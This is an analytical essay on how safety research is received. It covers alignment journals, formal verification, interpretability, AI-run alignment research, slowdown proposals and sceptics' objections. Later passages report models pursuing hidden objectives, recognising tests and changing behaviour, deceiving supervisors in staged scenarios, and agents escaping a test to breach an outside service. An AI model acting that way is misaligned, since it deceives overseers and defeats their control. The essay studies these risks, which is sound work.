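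The other option is a new journal for alignment. *An Alignment Journal*, a 2026 post about its planned features, says that machine learning conferences favour short-term capabilities over long-term understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. The plan is to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 per paper, and to have one reviewer of each accepted paper write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The organisers of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, tried both ideas on a smaller budget of about $850 per paper. They had worried that authors would dispute the summaries, but very few did.

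The journal's standards are almost the reverse of a conference's, and much of what the conferences accept as safety research would fail them. According to *The Alignment Journal*, a later post on its staff and scope, papers should make claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors welcome impossibility theorems, as well as failed attempts at a formal theory if the authors can explain the failure. They expect to reject benchmark papers without review, along with attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

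Even here, speculative work may struggle. When a reader asked whether the journal would consider unsettled philosophical ideas, one of its founders replied that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical field. The founders shared the worry about credibility that leads conference reviewers to ask for numbers.

The journal's senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford as well as researchers from independent alignment organisations, so it could bring the two communities closer together. But machine learning researchers mostly read conference papers, and authors cannot publish the same work in both the journal and a conference. Academics whose careers depend on conference papers therefore have a reason to send their good work to conferences instead. The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too new to show whether practitioners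 will read it.

### Weak work and work that is hard to measure

One view is that reviewers are doing their job by rejecting weak papers, and Jin's examples support it. A defence that works on two small models may fail on a third, and a paper proposing it should compare it with the best alternatives. Reviewers would make the same demands of a paper on image compression. They also reward safety work that meets these demands. ICLR (2025) gave one of its Outstanding Paper awards to a paper on making safety training harder to undo, a problem researchers can test on existing models.

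The opposing view is that reviewers favour whatever is easy to measure. An analysis of AI manuscripts from 2020 found that those using neural network terms were accepted more often, while those using terms from logic and symbolic reasoning were rejected more often. Accepted papers also tended to cite the same publications. Agent foundations papers use a lot of logic and cite an unusual literature, so they might be at a disadvantage on both counts. However, neural networks had been outperforming symbolic methods for years by then, so reviewers may have preferred them because they worked better.

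The small number of conceptual papers is weaker evidence than it looks. The dataset also contains only nine papers on AI control, which studies how to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Control researchers run experiments and report numbers, so the small number of control papers can't be explained by results that are hard to measure. The subfield is young, and many of its researchers publish elsewhere. Agent foundations researchers may not submit much to conferences either. Some of the safety researchers Krueger questioned in 2023 had never learned to write a conference paper.

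Safety researchers disagree about whether conferences value theory too little or too much. The founders of the journal think conferences neglect it. Pragmatic AI Safety says conferences reward it too much, especially when awarding prizes, and that reviewers prefer complicated methods to simple ones that work. Both complaints could be fair if reviewers like theorems about familiar learning problems but have little patience for conceptual work on future systems.

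Reviewers seem to hold experimental safety papers to much the same standards as other papers, and there is little sign of hostility to safety as a subject. But they have no quick way to tell good conceptual papers from bad ones. A reviewer can see within an hour that a baseline is missing, but it may take years to find out whether a new definition of agency was useful. Even for ordinary papers, one analysis of ICLR 2020 found that review scores were only weakly related to later citations after controlling for acceptance. A reviewer may be right to reject a conceptual paper, but the rejection is poor evidence against the plan behind it.

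ICLR makes its rejected papers public, so researchers could get better evidence there. They could use the language model that classified the accepted papers to classify every submission, then compare safety papers with other papers from the same year that received the same score.

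## How four ambitious proposals were received

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that even alignment researchers generally disagreed that their field was on track to solve alignment. They also doubted that existing projects covered the full range of plausible approaches. AE Studio, a technology company with an interest in alignment, ran the survey in the spring of 2024. About 125 researchers answered, nearly all of them after seeing a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety community.

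Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They were less enthusiastic about plans to have AI solve the safety problem, and still less about theoretical work such as designing provably safe systems. About two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

Most respondents were under 30 and nearly all came from one forum, so they may not represent the field, although 18 per cent said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio also prefers neglected approaches, so it has an interest in finding that the field neglects some. Still, the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their doubts about work they had chosen to do.

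The large surveys of practitioners did not cover particular plans, so the objections to the four proposals come mainly from individuals' essays, talks and forum posts, and from researchers who tested the methods. Most of these critics raised their objections between 2023 and 2026, and several work on AI safety or in a closely related area.

### Proving that a system is safe

Engineers usually find out whether a system is safe by testing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests will not be enough for very capable AI, because testers can miss a failure and a system might behave well only when it detects a test. The paper points out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. It calls for developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, such as a proof that the chance of a particular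 harm stays below a set limit.

Suppose an AI runs a regional power grid. Engineers and regulators first write a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It might require that the chance of any hospital losing power in a given year be below one in a million. Other engineers build a world model that predicts how generators, power lines and customers will respond to each command. The AI then proposes a plan for the next day. A separate program, the verifier, checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the plan meets the specification. The grid follows the plan only if the proof passes.

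The attraction is that nobody has to understand or trust the AI that proposed the plan. The AI could be a neural network no one can explain, as long as its plans pass the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. A world model at level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can see inside. At level 3, human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. Specifications run from none at all (level 0) to a complete account of everything humans might want (level 7). Engineers already write level 3 specifications, which cover narrow properties such as a drone staying inside a safe region. But Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and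 what happens next.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a system of symbols and not to the physical world. One example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification, which checks software by mathematical proof, to guarantee that bugs would not make its code fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect code would have left most of the risk in place.

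Biology is harder still. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had suggested that machines for making DNA could come with a proof that they will not produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body. A customer with the proof would still have to check that the actual machine matched the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

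One commenter thought this unfair, because the actual proposal was only for a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A program can compare an order with a list of known pathogens, and engineers could prove, without simulating anybody, that it does so correctly. However, the synthesiser would still make a new pathogen that was not on the list, and a very capable AI might design one.

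Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year, so an error rate of one in a million per step guarantees only about a 59 per cent chance of safety over the year. Somebody also has to estimate ε, presumably by testing, which is the method the guarantee was supposed to improve on.

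Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be impossible unless accurate models of the world could exist. But humans may be unable to audit the AI's own model. The verifier also has to rule out every serious harm, while the AI would need only one plan that works. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things that people might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. If the range is too wide, few useful plans will pass. For example, a delivery robot could never leave the depot if its plan had to be safe no matter what pedestrians did.

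The best answer from proponents of world models is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build world models, but a weaker one to call the result a guarantee. The maintainer of Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, made a similar complaint in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The maintainer likes formal verification, but said that a world model has only moved the original problem "around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and the maintainer would rather they spent the time working out which threats to worry about.

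Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson in a LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He pointed out that engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, for example by proving that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys.

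A commenter who described themselves as a great proponent of such methods still thought the methods had a limit. A programmer could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that it resists a large class of attacks, but not that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. That proof would need to describe every other system the program might affect.

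This seems right, and it separates two goals that both sides sometimes treat as one. Proving that a system can withstand attack requires a description of that system, but to prove that an AI will not harm anything, someone would have to describe everything it might harm.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

In the same discussion, Omohundro said that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. AI has gone well past that. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The result settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, and software checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step.

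AI can now verify ordinary software too. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann noted that engineers in industry seldom used formal verification, even for medical devices and aircraft, and predicted that AI would make it mainstream. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), Kohli and Chaudhuri describe Google DeepMind agents that wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

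These results largely answer the practical objection that proofs take too much effort. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that verification will no longer be extra work once AI can write verified software as easily as any other kind. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he expects the time needed to test and approve some specialised code to fall from months to hours.

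The results do not answer Dickson's objection, because each proof still depends on a specification and a model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries show only that the programs will not crash when they receive inputs under 64 megabytes at certain entry points, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. An engineer would be glad to have such a proof, but a program can run without crashing and still do serious harm.

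A specification can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The post gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A specification that is too weak causes more trouble than a false one because it can still be proved.

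The same post examines the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the computer had checked the main result.

Translating people's wishes into formal language is also a weak point in work on AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that automatic translation usually produces valid formal statements, but these often don't match what the user meant. Verifying a plan against a mistranslated statement can give false assurance. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably get it to complete its task safely.

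*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work at a company that sells verification services and benefits if customers believe this, but the OpenAI release and the review both support it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post by people who work in formal methods, also warns against assuming that AI's output is free of careless work just because it is formal.

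The checker can also be faulty. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have been very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. The developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that users can check a proof with several independent programs. Under heavy human supervision, Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent. This is a good solution to a problem that mathematicians can define exactly, but it would not help anyone define "harm".

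Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems but doubted that this would help with modelling the world. Dickson was right about theorem proving, and nothing in the recent software proofs contradicts the doubt about modelling. But Dickson also expected major help from AI to arrive only with superintelligence, if at all, and for software security it came much sooner.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had already turned the proposal into a research programme. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its output. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director and is now its technical adviser.

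The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped a plan to develop specialised AI because general models would probably soon have the same abilities. ARIA later gave up a planned funding round for physical systems and moved the programme's applications towards cybersecurity, saying that rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The agency moved £18 million from training AI to building verification tools.

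ARIA chose to start with software, where Dickson's objection is weakest, though it does not say that it changed course because the world is too hard to model. It still hopes to move on to power grids, clinical trials and other physical systems. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to check carefully.

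Many security specialists seem to see formal verification as one useful tool among several. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks it ninth in importance and predicts that it will secure a substantial share of vulnerable components but not remove all risk. Securing components this way falls far short of guaranteeing that a superintelligent system is safe, but engineers can do it now.

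### Explaining everything a network computes

Researchers could also try to prove something about the AI itself instead of checking each plan it proposes. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm a small neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code. A verification tool then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. To do the same for a large language model, researchers would first have to work out what it computes, which is the most ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability.

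The plan starts by breaking a network's activity into parts that people can understand. Individual artificial neurons are poor candidates because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as French text and the names of chemicals. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. When the model processes a word, the activity in one of its layers is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then uses f to build an approximate copy of x, written x̂. Training tries to minimise

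‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the copy, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. If the training works well, each entry in f corresponds to one recognisable concept, or "feature". Researchers would trace how features affect one another from layer to layer, then look for any that amount to a plan to deceive people.

Parts of this proposal have worked well. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

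An engineer would naturally object that the explanation leaves too much out. When OpenAI researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with an autoencoder's copy in 2024, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An autoencoder that loses so much could easily miss a rare but dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's later attempts to trace whole chains of reasoning gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

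Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and flags a prompt when the total is high enough. The important test used prompts of a different kind from those in training, because a safety monitor has to cope with attacks that its designers didn't expect.

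The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to deprioritize fundamental research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

A simple baseline, the linear probe, won the kind of comparison that conference reviewers ask for. The result is particularly strong evidence because the researchers specialised in the losing method and had good reason to want it to succeed. However, the test concerned one task, and a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, which don't exist for dangers nobody has thought of.

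Autoencoders may be more useful for finding unknown problems. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the objective, and autoencoders were among their methods. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. Access to the training data also helped, so the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

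Proponents also argue that the tools are still improving. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the long-term goal to a brain scan for AI and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He published the essay a month after DeepMind's negative results, and the two companies expected rather different things from interpretability.

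By December 2025 DeepMind's team had set out more modest aims in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. A practitioner who had always doubted complete reverse-engineering could agree with nearly all of this.

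The change of aims does not seem to have made interpretability less popular. It remains the largest subfield of safety at the main machine learning conferences, and it was one of the two favourites in the AE Studio survey. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like it because they can make visible progress in the short term, and worry that this makes it a comfortable place to get stuck. DeepMind's pragmatic approach is open to the same criticism, because a team that picks problems with measurable answers will make steady progress but may never reach the question of whether a model is hiding something.

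### Having AI do the alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI adopted an official plan to have AI do alignment research that might be too hard or too slow for people. It announced a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years.

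The team planned to start by building an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert. To train it, they would use other AI systems to help people judge work that was hard to judge alone. They would then run automated searches of the trained system for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. They also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose, to check that their tests could catch them. If everything passed, they could run many copies of the automated researcher and have them work out how to align a smarter AI.

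One of the team's main experiments imitated the problem of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues had a small model, comparable to GPT-2, label the answers to a set of questions, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

(student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

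For example, if the supervisor scores 60, GPT-4 scores 90 when trained on correct labels, and the student scores 75, the result is 0.5. A result of zero would mean that the student scored no higher than its supervisor.

The students did much better than their supervisors. When training also rewarded GPT-4 for sticking to its own confident answers, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues also warned that a future model might be better at imitating its supervisor's mistakes, which would make these results too optimistic.

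Critics object that the plan seems circular, because people would need to trust an AI to use its research on how to make AI trustworthy. A misaligned system could sabotage the work, and one that had only learned to please its raters could produce papers that were convincing but wrong. RLHF has the same weakness, but here the raters would be judging alignment research, which even safety researchers struggle to evaluate.

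Leike mainly replied that checking work is usually easier than producing it. He added that an automated researcher would not need to be superhuman to be useful, so people could start using one while they could still understand what it did. Both points hold for some kinds of research. A mathematician who could never have found a proof can still make sure the theorem is stated correctly and confirm that a computer has checked the proof. An engineer can test a new jailbreak filter by running it on a thousand prompts.

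Conceptual work is much harder to check, as conference reviewers have found, and AI can produce a lot of it. If the central problems of alignment are conceptual, automation could leave people with far more papers and no better idea which ones to believe.

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both leaders left the company. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power. The plan therefore failed for organisational reasons before anyone could find out whether it worked technically. Sceptics can fairly cite the episode as evidence about a company's commitment to safety, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can do alignment research.

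Researchers still pursue the idea, mostly by building smaller parts of it. In 2025 Anthropic built AI agents that examine other models for hidden problems and tried them on a model with a hidden objective, as in the four-team experiment. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time. Combining findings from many attempts raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Such agents are useful even if they often fail, because they are cheap to rerun and people can check what they report.

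By 2026 AI was doing more demanding research engineering. Few people could have written the verified kernel that Claude wrote for Lean. The kernel fits the general approach Omohundro hoped for, in which untrusted AI produces designs with proofs that trusted software can check. But Claude had unusually good conditions, with an expert supervisor and a precise definition of success. Research on whether a model is deceiving its users has no proof checker and often no agreed definition of success.

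Ammann lists the reliability of AI among ARIA's open questions and asks whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". ARIA's programme does not require blind trust in its AI agents, but how much the agents can help still depends on how well aligned they are.

The same ability also creates some of the danger, because an AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, and companies have stronger commercial reasons to use it for that. Using AI to study alignment helps only if alignment research keeps up with other AI research.

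### Slowing development on purpose

A slowdown would give the other three plans more time. Its supporters now include many of the people who would have to slow down. Pachocki signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, as did other company employees including Amodei, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Leike, who now works at Anthropic.

The statement argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Governments and companies might want more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked for US support in developing those tools.

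Governments would have to agree on what to limit, such as the computing power used in one training run or the amount of AI research that AI systems may do without people. They would then need a way to check that companies complied, perhaps by monitoring large data centres, and an agreed response to anyone who cheated. A decision to slow down would come only after all this, if at all. An engineer could therefore sign the statement while opposing a slowdown now.

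Enforcement is the hardest part of a slowdown. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. There is good reason to agree, because inspectors can count missiles, but a researcher can discover how to train a more capable model on the same chips without moving any equipment. On the other hand, the largest training runs need huge data centres that are difficult to hide, so an agreement might slow those runs for a while, even if it could not stop better algorithms from spreading.

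The signatories largely concede the objection about competition. In a personal comment on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI calls the situation a "deadly race" that no single participant is willing to leave. The signatories argue that governments have to be involved for this reason. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wants companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

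The wait could be long. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If governments are that slow, companies may automate AI research before governments agree on a way to pace it.

Anthropic has since tried a small slowdown on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

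Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, the competition objection is strong, because a six-week delay by a leading company barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay may still make Anthropic's own model safer, but it would matter much more to the rest of the world if rival companies did the same.

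Critics also suspect self-interest. Some online readers dismissed Amodei's June essay as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an established company supports rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. A slowdown could help the companies that are already ahead, especially if expensive safety requirements kept newcomers and free, open models out of the market. Employees of those companies often own shares in them.

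But self-interest alone does not explain the pattern of support very well, because the signatories work for companies that compete fiercely, and a freeze would not favour all of them equally. A leading company that delays its model also gives rivals a chance to catch up, although six weeks is a short delay to accept in exchange for a reputation for caution. Even if some signatories have selfish motives, the plan could still be good. Regulators would have more reason to worry about who writes the rules, and whether a small laboratory could afford to comply, than about the signatories' motives.

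## Which objections are technical and which come from past hype

The objections to the four proposals were mostly about remedies, but some practitioners doubt that there is a danger to address. Some of them have technical reasons, based on how AI systems work. Others no longer believe large claims about AI after seventy years of promises. Safety researchers need to know which kind of doubter they are talking to, because a new experiment may persuade someone with a technical objection but will look like one more announcement to someone who no longer believes such claims.

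### A test for objections

Engineers who raise a technical objection name a mechanism and say what evidence would defeat the objection. Such an objection applies to some claims about AI but not to others, whereas one that comes from past hype would apply just as well to any large claim about AI.

Suppose an engineer said in 2020 that language models would never be good at long multiplication because they had a fixed amount of computation per word, however long the problem. This was a technical objection. It applied to multiplication but not to translation, and a model that multiplied reliably would have disproved it. Developers later got around the problem by training models to write out intermediate steps. Another engineer might have said that people had been promising thinking machines since the 1950s and had always been wrong. This objection came from past hype, and it would have applied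 equally to chess programs and machine translation, both of which now work very well.

The test does not show which objections are true. Events overtook the objection about multiplication, while anyone who dismissed every forecast of driverless cars everywhere by 2020 as hype was right. People can also make the same objection in either form:

| Objection | As an objection from hype | As a technical objection |
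|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off | Experts have always said it was twenty years away | AI improves fastest at work that software can check, and most work isn't like that |
| Current methods cannot reach it | Every new method gets oversold | Some skills need practice in the real world, where mistakes are costly |
| AI is a tool without goals | Machines with goals are science fiction | A system that misreads orders will fail long before anyone gives it power |
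| We can switch it off | People have always controlled their machines | Separate, simpler systems can limit what an AI reaches and stop it |
| Warnings are marketing | Technology companies exaggerate everything | This warning supports a rule that would hurt the company's rivals |

Most of the arguments below come from essays that academics, programmers and writers published in 2025 and 2026. Only some of these people are practitioners, and each gives only their own view, so Field's questionnaire is a better guide to how common each objection is.

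### "AGI is too far off"

Anyone who says AGI is decades away needs to explain what AI still lacks. A good candidate is skill at work that software can't check. Reinforcement learning has made models very good at coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. If AI keeps improving mainly at what software can check, it could pass every exam and still be decades from AGI.

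People who expect AGI soon reply that doubters keep underestimating AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI abilities, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete about half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the horizon for certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

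Even forecasters who know these figures well have guessed too low. In January 2026, when the leading model's time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

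Mathematics has moved even faster. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by people who expect AGI soon and people who do not. They agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

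But these results do not answer the objection about work that is hard to mark, because software can check a proof. METR tested models on some of that work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

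Results from real workplaces also lag behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. The extrapolated task length at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times what Google saw.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks also doubled every four months, real work would be about twenty months behind the benchmarks. More importantly, the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. A growing gap would suggest that the benchmarks measure something other than real work, whereas a constant lag would only delay AGI.

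It is no longer plausible that difficult intellectual work will be beyond AI for generations. The narrower objection about judgement has held up so far, but it would fail if models began to choose research directions as well as they write code. It is also an objection about timing, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 could still want people to start on alignment now if they think the work might take twenty years.

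### "Current methods cannot reach it"

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He also calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself, a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

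The claim about scaling is technical because it concerns one specific method, and a sufficiently capable language model would refute it. The remark about the 1960s comes from past hype. A sixty-year-old idea may be wrong or may just have been early. Neural networks are now the basis of nearly everything in the field, though most AI researchers neglected them for decades.

An objection is more useful if it identifies what current methods lack. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest one such limitation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). DeepMind's AlphaZero took a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself any number of times and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved with practice, but they took more than two decades because each new version had to drive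 among real people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences or an organisation's knowledge is mostly unwritten.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the delay comes from the amount of data today's AI needs, and future AI may need less. The comparison is slightly unfair because a teenager has already spent sixteen years watching how objects and people move, but a general-purpose model also starts a new task with a great deal of earlier training.

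AI may also help researchers find whatever is missing. Williams cites METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

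In a 2026 note, Narayanan doubted that automating research tasks would lead to an explosion in AI abilities. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan expects something similar in research, where people will keep doing the parts that are too hard to specify as tasks.

This objection is unresolved, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the argument for existential risk does not depend on any particular method and companies change methods when they find better ones. For example, they added training on problems with checkable answers after it became clear that predicting text was not enough.

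### "AI is a tool without goals"

Many engineers see no more reason to attribute desires to a language model than to a spreadsheet. Narayanan and Kapoor offer an argument for this intuition. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so they would never give such work to one that misread its orders badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

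This argument would fail if a system behaved well while people were checking it and badly once they trusted it. Laboratory tests have produced some evidence of this. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a scientific review chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, says that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. In other tests, safety researchers put models in fictional workplaces where an assigned goal conflicted with their supervisors' wishes, and some models deceived the supervisors. The researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that some models can deceive supervisors, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

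Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look for it before and during use, and better AI also helps them detect it. This is a reasonable hope, though deception is harder to detect in a model that recognises tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and breached Hugging Face. An AI system can do something like this without desires of its own, and may need only a task, some tools and a route that nobody has blocked.

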